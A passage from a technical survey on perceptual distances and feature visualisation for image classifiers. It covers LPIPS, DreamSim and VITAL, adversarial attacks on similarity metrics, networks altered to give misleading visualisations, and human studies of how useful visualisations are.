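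The best perceptual distance depends on the kind of similarity being measured. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether the distance between two crops of a real texture is smaller than the distance between a real crop and a generated one. DreamSim passed this test more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS, even though DISTS was designed for textures.

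*What Comes Next?* (2026) used DreamSim to compare generated illustrations with the real next page of a story. Across 32 system configurations, the average DreamSim distance had a correlation of −0.98 with image similarity measured by CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. At that level of averaging, DreamSim added little information beyond CLIP's.

None of these distances fully replaces human judgement. *CLPIPS* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which even modern methods had far from perfect correlations with human perception. To address this, it fine-tunes LPIPS on people's own rankings of AI-generated images.

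### Which loss networks work best

AlexNet and VGG were old by 2018, and better classifiers might provide better distances. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training 722 networks on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for image classification, and comparing each network's accuracy with its agreement with the human judgements that Zhang and colleagues had collected. They left the channels unweighted.

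Agreement with human judgements rose with classification accuracy at first, then fell. The best distances came from networks that classified 20 to 40 percent of the test images correctly. A ResNet, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers, scored 69.1 percent for agreement with 6 layers and 67.6 percent with 200. Stopping the 200-layer network's training early raised its score to 69.5 percent.

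Kumar and colleagues could not find the cause of the decline. They ruled out several explanations, including the number of object categories, skip connections and a greater reliance on fine detail. Comparing Gram matrices or channel means instead of individual positions raised the scores slightly, but the decline remained.

The training objective matters too. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, 2026) trained networks with the same architecture and data on different mixtures of two objectives, classifying images and modelling which images are likely to occur. On the same set of human judgements, a network trained on a mixture agreed with people better than one trained on either objective alone.

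Predicting human judgements is only one use of a loss network. In *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023) tested 14 architectures, each at four layers from early to late, on four tasks. The first was to predict the human judgements. For the other three, they used the loss to train new networks for super-resolution, for finding roads in aerial photographs, and for compressing images into short codes that a classifier could use.

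The next table gives the average rank of some of the architectures, using the best layer for each measure. A rank of 1 is best and 14 is worst.

| Loss network | ImageNet accuracy | Human judgements | Super-resolution | Roads | Image codes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 7.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 4.5 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
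| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 3.5 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 78.6% | 12.5 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 73.4% | 4.5 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 10.5 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 10.8 |

The three VGG networks without batch normalisation had the best overall ranks. The VGG with batch normalisation ranked lower, but it was also trained with a different learning rate, so batch normalisation may not be the cause.

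The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of architecture. The worst architecture at its best layer performed about as well as the best architecture at its worst layer. Early layers were usually best for super-resolution, and middle or late layers for predicting human judgements. Early layers may have done better on super-resolution partly because Pihlgren and colleagues measured it with pixel accuracy and SSIM.

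In these tests, higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict better results, and later layers were not consistently better than earlier ones, contrary to two common assumptions about reusing trained networks. Success on one task also did not predict success on another. The study tested only 14 architectures, too few to confirm or refute the rise and fall that Kumar and colleagues had found.

### Small changes that alter the distance

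The scores above describe typical distortions. Optimising an image against a distance can also produce unusual images, for which the distance may be much less reliable.

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) selected 12,227 of the patch triplets on which people had agreed unanimously. They took the distorted patch that a distance ranked closer to the original and used gradient descent to find a small change that would make it rank farther away. No pixel value could change by more than 1.5 percent of its full range. In a separate test, they changed only one pixel. The table shows how often the ranking flipped when the distance had originally agreed with people.

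| Distance | Small changes to many pixels | Change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agrees with people more often than SSIM on ordinary distortions, but its rankings were easier to overturn in both tests. In the experiment that started from noise, minimising LPIPS reduced the distance but left visible artefacts. People may therefore see no difference between two images with a large LPIPS distance, or notice one when the distance is small.

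*R-LPIPS* (2023) attributes this weakness to the underlying networks, whose activations are sensitive to adversarial changes, and proposes a more robust version of LPIPS. Removing the sensitivity improves the metric for judging images, but it also removes a property that a researcher studying the original network may want to find.

### Human agreement and probing

A probe should reveal which differences between images matter to the network, but a distance fitted to human judgements gives more weight to the differences that matter to people.

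The fitted weights of LPIPS show how large this change can be. In the AlexNet version, Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the weights were exactly zero. The share of zeros fell from 80 percent in the first convolutional layer to 28 percent in the fifth. A channel with zero weight may still be useful to AlexNet. It may respond to something that the small patches did not test, or duplicate information from another channel.

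In the earlier example with activations of (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), setting the second and third weights to zero reduces the distance from 0.64 to 0. The network still responds differently to the two images, and its later layers may use that difference. The fitted distance does not penalise it, so gradient descent could produce an image at distance zero while the network's activations were still far from matching.

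Fitting can also make two networks seem more alike. When Kumar and colleagues fitted channel weights for the ResNets with 6 and 200 layers, the gap between the networks' scores shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8. These scores measure agreement with human judgements and do not compare the networks' full activation spaces. Fine-tuning the loss network itself, as in DreamSim, goes further, because the activations then come from a different network than the one under study.

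A fitted distance can still be useful if it comes from a separate network. A researcher could optimise an image using the unweighted activations of the network under study, and use LPIPS from another network to keep the image close to a starting photograph. Ghildyal and Liu report that in 2020 Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS to limit the size of the changes in adversarial examples. That work aimed to defend classifiers, but the same constraint would work with a probing objective.

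The researcher could instead use the fitted distance only to measure the result, not to optimise it. For example, after generating an image from each of two networks by matching the same photograph's activations, the researcher could use LPIPS or DreamSim to estimate which image looks more like the photograph. The distance should not be computed with either of the networks being compared, because it could favour that network's image. Pihlgren and colleagues warn of a similar bias in super-resolution, where a perceptual distance would favour results from the loss network used to compute it.

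Even a separate network may share some of the same weaknesses. To mislead the AlexNet version of LPIPS, Ghildyal and Liu slightly warped 2,726 patches and then adjusted their pixel values. The strongest version of this attack also flipped 43 percent of the correct rankings by the VGG version of LPIPS and 33 percent of those by DISTS, compared with 12 percent for the plain pixel difference. If a conclusion depends on how similar the optimised images look, the researcher should therefore check it with people as well as with a fitted distance.

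## How the optimisation shapes the image

A loss measures how well an image meets an objective, but many images can meet it equally well. The one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting image, how the program represents the image, and any prior. The same objective can therefore produce noise, an adversarial image that looks like an ordinary photograph, or a readable picture.

Much of the evidence comes from feature visualisation, but perceptual losses rely on the same gradient descent, so they can have the same problems.

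### Where the noise comes from

If a researcher starts from random noise and raises a unit's activation without any prior, the resulting image is full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. According to *Feature Visualization*, careful tuning of the step size does not remove them. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports a similar effect in whole classifiers, which labelled unrecognisable images as familiar objects with near certainty. Even after a network was retrained to reject these images, the same procedure produced new ones that fooled it.

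The gradient seems to be part of the cause. Many networks shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions, which move the filter by more than one position at a time. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time across a row of seven covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two outputs, and the others to only one. If the filter's weights are all 1 and the objective is the sum of the outputs, the gradient for the seven pixels is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1.

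Gradient ascent from a row of identical grey pixels therefore raises pixels 3 and 5 twice as fast as their neighbours, and stripes appear. With a stride of 1, the gradient would be uniform except near the edges. In two dimensions, a three-by-three filter with a stride of 2 covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times, which produces a checkerboard pattern.

Max pooling has a similar effect, because backpropagation sends the whole derivative to the position with the largest activation in each patch. In a two-by-two patch, the other three positions receive no gradient. Average pooling divides the derivative evenly among all four, which may be one reason Gatys and colleagues got slightly better-looking images with it.

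Some of the unrecognisable images of 2014 came from evolutionary algorithms, which don't need gradients, so the gradient can't be the whole explanation. The stripes in the example also reflect a property of the layer, since pixels 3 and 5 affect its output more. They are misleading only as a guide to how the network processes photographs, which rarely contain such patterns.

### Frequency penalties and random transformations

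The simplest way to suppress noise is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image after each step, but this also suppresses real edges. Suppose a unit detects an edge by computing p − q for two neighbouring pixels, and the target activation is 3. If the loss also includes half the squared difference between the pixels, it is lowest when the difference is 2 instead of 3, so the edge in the image is too weak. Blurring with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges, reduces this problem slightly.

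Another remedy shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step. In the strided example, shifting the row by one pixel in half of the steps gives each interior pixel a gradient of 2 in half of the steps and 1 in the rest, so the stripes average out. *Feature Visualization* combined shifts of up to 16 pixels with rescaling by up to 5 percent and rotation by up to 5 degrees for most of its images.

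Random transformations favour patterns that activate the unit in many positions and orientations, so they can hide a response that depends on exact placement. Unless the reference image is transformed in the same way, the feature loss also penalises the shift itself, which is likely to blur the result.

### Changing how the program represents the image

A Fourier basis describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine stripes. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so the broad waves carry most of the contrast. *Feature Visualization* rescales the waves to give all frequencies equal energy, and separates correlated colours in a similar way. Each gradient step then changes the broad waves more, and the fine waves less, than a step taken directly on pixel values would.

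The earlier unit that outputs 2p − q, with a target of 3, shows the effect. If we write the pixels as p = a + b/3 and q = a − b/3, then a is their average, b controls their difference, and the output is a + b. Gradient descent on a and b changes both by equal amounts, so if both pixels start at 1 (a = 1 and b = 0), it ends at a = 2 and b = 1.

| Method | p | q | Difference | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
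| Pixels, starting from 1 and 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Pixels, starting from 2 and 2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Average and rescaled difference, starting from 1 and 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Pixels with a penalty on their squared difference | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All four solutions match the target exactly. From the same starting image, gradient descent reaches a smoother solution in the rescaled basis than in pixels, even though the rescaling adds no penalty and rules out no images.

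The effect of the basis is less clear in a real network. *Feature Visualization* reports that ordinary gradient descent kept improving over very long runs, so the basis might only speed it up. However, the basis seemed to reduce fine patterns when no other remedy was used, which suggests that it favours different solutions.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* shows that switching from pixels to the Fourier basis gave attractive style transfer with a network that had previously given poor results. In a comparison of networks, a poor image may therefore result from a difficult optimisation, even if the network represents the relevant patterns well.

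Repeated runs with the same objective place the same features in different parts of the image. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* aligns several images by building each from a component they all share and one of its own. A researcher could use this method to align images from two networks, but the shared component would also make the images more alike.

### Learned generators and DEXTER

A learned generator restricts the search to images that resemble its training data. The researcher adjusts the generator's input while the weights of both the generator and the network under study stay fixed. This method produces the most realistic images, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the generator. For example, a generator trained on street photographs might produce a whole car for a unit that responds only to wheels.

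Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text, as the prior. They optimise the text prompt instead of the pixels:

1. BERT, a language model, fills the gaps in a partly written sentence. A set of adjustable numbers placed before the sentence influences its choice of words.
2. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence.
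3. The classifier under study processes the image. The loss falls as the activation of the chosen class or unit rises.
4. Backpropagation carries the derivatives back through all three networks to the adjustable numbers, which are the only values that change.

The gradient was often too weak by the time it reached those numbers, so Carnemolla and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that steers BERT towards the words with the best average results so far.

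Prompts were tested on 30 ImageNet classes. The features tested were core features, which belong to the object itself, for half of the classes and spurious features, such as a typical background, for the other half. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100, that activated the intended class.

| Prompt | Core features | Spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86 | 43 |
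| Description written by ChatGPT | 79 | 41 |
| DEXTER | 88 | 63 |
| DEXTER without the auxiliary loss | 8 | 16 |

For the core features, the class name alone worked almost as well as the optimised prompt. Stable Diffusion can already draw a typical member of the class, so a successful image of a core feature is weak evidence about the classifier. The gain of 20 images for the spurious features is stronger evidence that the optimisation found something specific to the classifier. In a robust ResNet-50, for instance, none of the five most active features for the class "dog sled" included a sled.

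Carnemolla and colleagues started some runs with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and report that DEXTER still recovered features of the correct class. This makes the starting word less of a concern, but it does not show which details the classifier requires and which ones Stable Diffusion merely tends to add. DEXTER also cannot easily reveal whether the classifier responds to fine noise, because Stable Diffusion rarely generates it.

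### How the starting image affects the result

Starting near a photograph can give a very different image from starting with noise, even when the loss is the same. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tested this with a loss that matches the feature loss up to a constant. They took two photographs, a source and a guide, and searched for an image close to the source with activations close to those of the guide. Instead of using an image prior, they limited how far each colour value could move from the source.

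The next table shows their results for CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The last two columns give the remaining distance to the guide's activations as a percentage of the original distance between source and guide. FC7 is the second layer without a spatial grid.

| Largest change to a colour value (out of 255) | Second convolutional layer | FC7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 32% |
| 10 | 66% | 12% |
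| 25 | 45% | 5% |

When each pixel value could change by at most 10, people could barely see the changes. Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of photographs and altered one photograph in each pair, the source, so that its activations in layer FC7 of CaffeNet matched those of the other, the guide. CaffeNet then gave 95 percent of the altered photographs the guide's label and none of them the source's.

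The altered photograph still resembled the source in the early layers. Of the first-layer units active for either image, 78 percent were active for both, compared with only 12 percent at FC7.

Sabour and colleagues then used the method of Mahendran and Vedaldi to reconstruct an image from the altered photograph's deep activations. The reconstruction resembled the guide, so it looked completely different from the altered photograph, although the two have similar deep activations. A researcher who saw only the reconstruction might think that the layer represents roughly what people see in the guide, without knowing that an image with no visible trace of the guide can have nearly the same activations.

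*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that such adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images, so its existence doesn't mean that the network often confuses photographs in practice.

Training may not be the main cause of the effect either. With a limit of 10, the remaining distance at FC7 was also 12 percent in a CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights, and 26 percent with ordinary random weights. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible.

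Sabour and colleagues' method often failed at layer FC7 of a CaffeNet fine-tuned on a dataset of photographic styles. They suspect that fine-tuning had distorted the layer's general representation of images, so that distances within it were no longer useful for the loss. Differences between images optimised on two checkpoints could therefore come from a change in how well the loss works.

### Networks altered to give misleading images

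Several groups have changed a network so that its visualisations no longer reflect its behaviour on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier. One new unit responds to photographs of feathers, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

The circuit contains a detector that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for optimised ones. The detector is easy to train because an image that starts as noise looks artificial throughout the optimisation. An output of 1 blocks the signal from an existing doughnut unit, and an output of 0 blocks the signal from the feather unit. Gradient ascent from noise therefore follows only the doughnut signal.

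Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no detector because optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs. They added units that respond only to activations above the range that natural images produce. These units stay at zero for all natural images but dominate the visualisation.

In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a network's weights so that, from any likely starting image, the gradient points towards a picture of their choice. This avoids adding parts that an inspection could find. A second loss keeps the activations for natural images close to their original values. In the idealised case, each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the chosen picture. At 10 percent per step, about half a percent of the initial distance remains after 50 steps.

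The proof assumes plain gradient ascent from a known range of starting images. The method still worked, but less precisely, in experiments that added random transformations. In a ResNet-50, the visualisation showed the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian and the green of a tennis ball, but not the layout of the target picture.

In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned AlexNet to change which photographs activate a channel most. Goldfish then appeared among the top photographs for many channels in the fifth convolutional layer, but the optimised images hardly changed. One still suggested cats, although most of that channel's top photographs showed goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues did not try to change the optimised images, so this result is not evidence that such images are harder to manipulate.

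| Attack | What changed | What stayed the same | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, added circuit | New units at the end of Inception-V1 | Responses to photographs, almost entirely (accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%) | Visualisations show any chosen picture |
| Geirhos and colleagues, silent units | New units in one layer of a ResNet-50 | Original weights and accuracy | All 512 visualisations in the layer look nearly identical |
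| Bareeva and colleagues | Weights | Architecture, and approximately the accuracy and the activations for natural images | The visualisation resembles a chosen picture |
| Nanfack and colleagues | Weights | Architecture, accuracy to within half a point, and largely the optimised images | Other photographs become the top ones |

All four attacks require access to the model, and none targeted a perceptual loss. A matching objective that starts from noise would probably be vulnerable to the added circuit, because its images also look artificial for much of the optimisation.

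### Evidence from unaltered networks

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary Inception-V1 processes optimised images and photographs differently. They optimised images for the output classes and compared the activations these images produced in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

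They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images. This conclusion may be too strong, because an optimised image might exaggerate one feature that matters in photographs and leave out everything that usually accompanies it, which would also lower the similarity. The result does show that such an image is not a typical example of its class.

Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a researcher knows exactly which images give the lowest and highest values. For neural networks in general, this knowledge provably cannot guarantee a better prediction of the unit's activation on other images than always guessing 0.5.

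In an image with a single pixel x, between 0 and 1, one unit's activation might rise to almost 1 as soon as x leaves 0, while another's stays near 0 until x almost reaches 1. Both activations have the same minimum and maximum, but at x = 0.5 one is near 1 and the other is near 0.

The proof concerns the worst case, so visualisations may still be useful for many real units. It also applies only to objectives that seek a maximum or minimum. Matching activations instead establishes that two particular images produce nearly the same activations in a layer. This holds however the researcher found the second image, but it doesn't determine how the network responds to other images.

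### Checks for a probe

These findings suggest four checks for anyone who uses a perceptual loss to study a network. The checks guard against ordinary mistakes but may not expose deliberate manipulation by someone who knows about them.

1. Use several starting images, including different samples of noise and at least one photograph. When comparing two networks, first measure how much the results vary within each one. If two runs on the same network differ as much as runs on different networks, the images are not evidence of a difference between the networks.
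2. Use several priors, including none, and apply the same ones to both networks. Run each prior without the objective as well. Details that appear with only one prior, or that remain when the objective is gone, probably come from the prior.
3. Measure the final match without penalties or random transformations, and compare it with a meaningful distance. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the average distance between two photographs. The distance from the reference to the nearest photograph of the same class is a stricter standard, and many of the altered photographs that Sabour and colleagues made came closer than that. If one network's match is much worse than the other's, the images may differ only because the optimisation failed.
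4. Compare the optimised image's activations with those of natural images in several layers, then test on photographs whatever the image suggests about the network. The photographs should cover the whole range of activations, because an attack can replace the top ones. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, the attack that suppressed each channel's top ten photographs left a rank correlation of 0.53, on average, between the channel's old and new ordering of images. Much of its original behaviour was therefore still detectable in the other photographs.

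## Style-transfer terms in feature visualisation

An image optimised for one channel may show only one of the things that the channel responds to. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by adding a style-transfer term that makes several images of the same channel differ in style. VITAL, a 2025 method by Görgün and colleagues, replaces the usual objective with a style-transfer loss. For both methods, it matters whether people learn anything from the images that they couldn't learn from photographs.

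### The diversity term

Alexander Mordvintsev introduced the diversity term, and Chris Olah refined its use. It works as follows:

1. Start several images from noise and compute each one's Gram matrix in a chosen layer.
2. Write each matrix as one long list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of images.
3. Add up the similarities and reverse the sign. The result is the diversity term.
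4. Adjust all the images by gradient ascent to raise the channel's activation and the diversity term together.

Written as a formula, the term is

Diversity = − Σ (G_a · G_b) / (|G_a| |G_b|)

where G_a and G_b are the Gram matrices of images a and b. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images, so each pair counts twice. Style transfer pulls an image's Gram matrix towards that of a painting, while this term pushes the images' matrices apart.

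The earlier example of a layer with two channels and two positions shows which differences matter. Image A has a vertical edge on the left and a horizontal edge on the right. Image B has the two edges swapped, and image C has both on the left. A new image, E, has only the vertical edge.

| Pair of images | Cosine similarity | Diversity term |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (edges swapped) | 1 | −2 |
| A and C (edges together) | 0.71 | −1.41 |
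| A and E (horizontal edge missing) | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Swapping the edges doesn't improve the term. This is useful because repeated runs of feature visualisation tend to place the same features in different parts of the image, and a term that compared positions would count this as diversity. Scaling all the activations by the same factor has no effect either, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale.

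*Feature Visualization* also mentions a simpler option, penalising the cosine similarity between the examples themselves, and notes that the benefits of the different forms are not well understood.

### What the term revealed in GoogLeNet

The article applies the diversity term to GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1. In the clearest case, channel 143 of layer mixed4a, ordinary optimisation gives an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has upward-curving edges, so the channel seems to respond mostly to fur.

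Photographs that activate the channel broadly confirm this. One shows a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The spoon is stronger evidence than the optimised images because a dog-head detector would be unlikely to respond to it.

In the other examples, the term changes the interpretation to varying degrees. It produces four variations on a curved pattern for channel 97 of mixed4a, and several kinds of ball for channel 9 of mixed5a. Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious feature in common. According to the article, such mixtures suggest that single channels may not be the right units for understanding a network.

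These are a few selected examples, and the article warns that rewarding diversity can add unrelated details, such as eyes. If a unit responds only to vertical edges, A and E in the table activate it equally, but the pair scores better on diversity than two copies of E. Gradient ascent can therefore add a horizontal edge to one image even though the edge doesn't affect the unit's activation.

A missing detail is therefore better evidence than an added one. If an image without eyes activates channel 143 strongly, eyes aren't necessary for strong activation. If eyes appear in only one of the images, the diversity term may have put them there. A researcher should also check each image's activation separately, because the combined objective can favour more diverse images even if they activate the channel less.

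The images may also differ in unnatural ways. Someone studying the ball channel might want footballs in one image and golf balls in another, but the term doesn't require this. In earlier work, Wei and colleagues grouped the activations of training photographs into clusters and optimised one image for each cluster. The article suggests that this method can separate the variants more naturally, but may be less helpful for predicting how the network behaves on other data.

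The article also uses an alignment term for the opposite purpose, to make images more alike. To show how two channels interact, the article optimises a series of images for a weighted mixture of the channels' activations, shifting the weight gradually from one channel to the other. The alignment term keeps the images' activations similar in a lower layer, and the images also share some adjustable values. Both techniques make the series look smoother, so a gradual transition is not evidence that the network represents the two patterns as gradual variations of each other.

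### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

Activation maximisation often fills an image with copies of one pattern. VITAL instead matches the image's activations to those of reference photographs, using the sort-matching procedure described earlier:

1. Choose the references. For a class, these are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 patches of training photographs that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
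2. In several layers, sort each channel's activations for every reference, and average the sorted lists.
3. Use the averaged values as the sort-matching targets for the image under optimisation.
4. Adjust the image to reduce the squared differences, with small penalties on noise and on large pixel values.

Suppose a channel has three positions, and its sorted activations are (0, 2, 4) for one reference and (2, 2, 8) for another. The averaged list is (1, 2, 6). If the channel's activations for the image are (5, 0, 3), their targets are (6, 1, 2), and the mean squared difference is 1. An image with the same pattern everywhere might give (6, 6, 6). This image would score higher under activation maximisation, but its sort-matching loss is about 13.7 because each reference has only one strong activation.

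Matching everything in the references can also bring in irrelevant background. A unit that detects animals' ears may have many references with grass in them, although the grass doesn't affect the unit. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before matching. They compute the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit and divides its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. If a grass channel has a relevance of zero, the product is zero, so the image doesn't have to contain grass to match the references.

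When visualising classes, they normally leave out the relevance scores. When they added them for the mushroom class "agaric", the image showed only the cap and its colouring. They describe this as a trade-off, since people recognise the whole object more easily, but the partial image is more faithful to what the classifier uses.

VITAL can also separate mixtures like the one in channel 55. Görgün and colleagues grouped the 1,000 patches that most activated a unit into clusters and used each cluster as a separate set of references. For one ResNet-50 channel, the clusters produced separate images of a burrito and a dog's body. For another, they produced a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a bird. The variety comes from the photographs rather than a diversity term, so the method can't reveal a variant missing from them.

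### How VITAL compares with other methods

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process the patches together. They compared it mainly with three methods:

- Fourier optimisation follows *Feature Visualization*.
- MACO fixes the strength of each wave in the image at a typical value and adjusts only the wave's position.
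- DeepInversion raises the score of a class while also matching stored statistics of activations.

The next table shows how often CLIP, which played no part in making the images, identified the intended class.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7% | 13% | 30% | 67% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 3% | 7% | – | 64% | 66% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5% | 9% | 10% | 59% | 71% |
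| ViT-L/16 | 2% | 4% | – | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L/32 | 10% | 18% | – | 56% | 66% |

VITAL's images are the easiest to recognise. For ViT-L/16, CLIP recognised them more often than real photographs, perhaps because an image that matches the average of 50 photographs is more typical of its class than most single photographs.

The ResNet-50 itself classified 99.9 percent of its VITAL images correctly, compared with 29 percent for MACO and 21 percent for Fourier optimisation. VITAL's result is less impressive than it looks, because a ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the mean activation of each channel in the last block, and VITAL matches these channels' activations. With a perfect match, the image would receive the average scores of the reference photographs, so the network would almost certainly assign it to their class.

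The low scores of the other two methods are surprising, because both directly maximise the activation of the class. Both methods optimised small random crops of the image, while the classifier was probably given the whole image in the test, which may partly explain the scores.

In a study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name and how well images of inner units matched photographs that activated those units. They also described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, but the second gave it an advantage because participants compared the images with the same kind of photographs that VITAL uses as references.

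VITAL still fails on some complex scenes. Its images of ambulances and vacuum cleaners were hard to interpret, and its image of a Persian cat had an unrealistic structure. Görgün and colleagues attribute the lost local detail to the matching loss. Sorting each channel separately may also make it harder to put the parts together correctly.

### How much comes from the reference photographs

Without relevance scores, VITAL's loss for a class doesn't include the class unit, so the class affects the loss only through the choice of photographs. If most photographs of a fish show a person holding it, the generated image may include the person's hands, whether or not the classifier uses them to recognise the fish.

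Görgün and colleagues varied the references for the ResNet-50 to see how much they mattered.

| Reference photographs | Classified correctly by the ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from the class | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 from the class | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| From the class, but outside the training set | 99.3% | 61.6% |
| From the class, plus 5 others | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| From the class, plus 20 others | 99.9% | 47.3% |

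Adding 20 unrelated photographs made the images much harder for CLIP to recognise, but hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. When the references were random photographs from any class, the images lost all coherence. The references therefore determine much of what appears in the images, but results with photographs from outside the training set show that the network doesn't need to have seen the references before.

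The network still affects the image, because it determines which properties of the photographs the loss compares. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that even a loss network with random weights preserved the main features of an image, so running VITAL on such a network with the same photographs could show how much of a recognisable image depends on training. A researcher comparing two trained networks should also give both the same photographs, because choosing each unit's own top patches would mix differences between the photographs with differences in how the networks process them.

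### Synthetic images against photographs

If an image explains a channel, people who see it should be able to predict which photographs activate that channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using images made by the 2017 method. In their first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

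Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images as references. They reached 92 percent with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. They did little better than guessing without references.

A second experiment with 23 people, including 13 non-experts, varied the number of reference images. Borowski and colleagues used a diversity term whenever they showed more than one synthetic image of the same kind.

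| References | Diversity term in the synthetic images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | No | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | Yes | 72% | 91% |

Photographs worked better than synthetic images, whether or not the synthetic images were made with the diversity term. The term's effect is unclear because the conditions with and without it also differed in the number of images and in whether weakly activating images were present. Separating these effects would require a test with nine synthetic images made without the term.

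One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage as references because the participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to predict how a network handles natural images. This answer is reasonable for that purpose, but the test can't measure whether synthetic images reveal a response to something photographs rarely contain.

Photographs no longer had an advantage in a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate a unit more. This tests whether people know which part of the photograph causes the response.

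About 67 percent chose correctly after seeing nine synthetic images, roughly the same as with photographs. Without any reference images, 60 percent chose correctly, and always choosing the copy with the main object less covered would have been correct 63 percent of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues describe their synthetic images as "diverse", so they probably used the diversity term too. Even so, the synthetic images didn't give people the better understanding of causes that supporters of feature visualisation had expected.

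Later studies used the same kind of task to test newer methods. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 participants took such a test, and both the visualisation method and the network affected how often they chose correctly. Görgün and colleagues gave a similar test to 42 people. For inner units of a ResNet-50, they chose correctly 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with Fourier optimisation.

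These percentages correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so the differences are small. The test covered only nine inner units, and its results don't include a condition with photographs alone. That condition matters particularly for VITAL, which builds its images from photographs, because people might learn just as much from the originals.

### What people can guess without the images

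Another weakness of the task that Borowski and colleagues used is that people may recognise the wrong answer from the weakly activating images without understanding the channel. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which should carry almost no information about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer.

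Guessing by elimination is therefore easier for some networks than for others. In an earlier study, the ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the transformer 80 percent, but subtracting each network's baseline reverses their order. Elimination probably doesn't explain why photographs beat synthetic images, because photographs also won when people saw a single strongly activating image and had nothing to eliminate.

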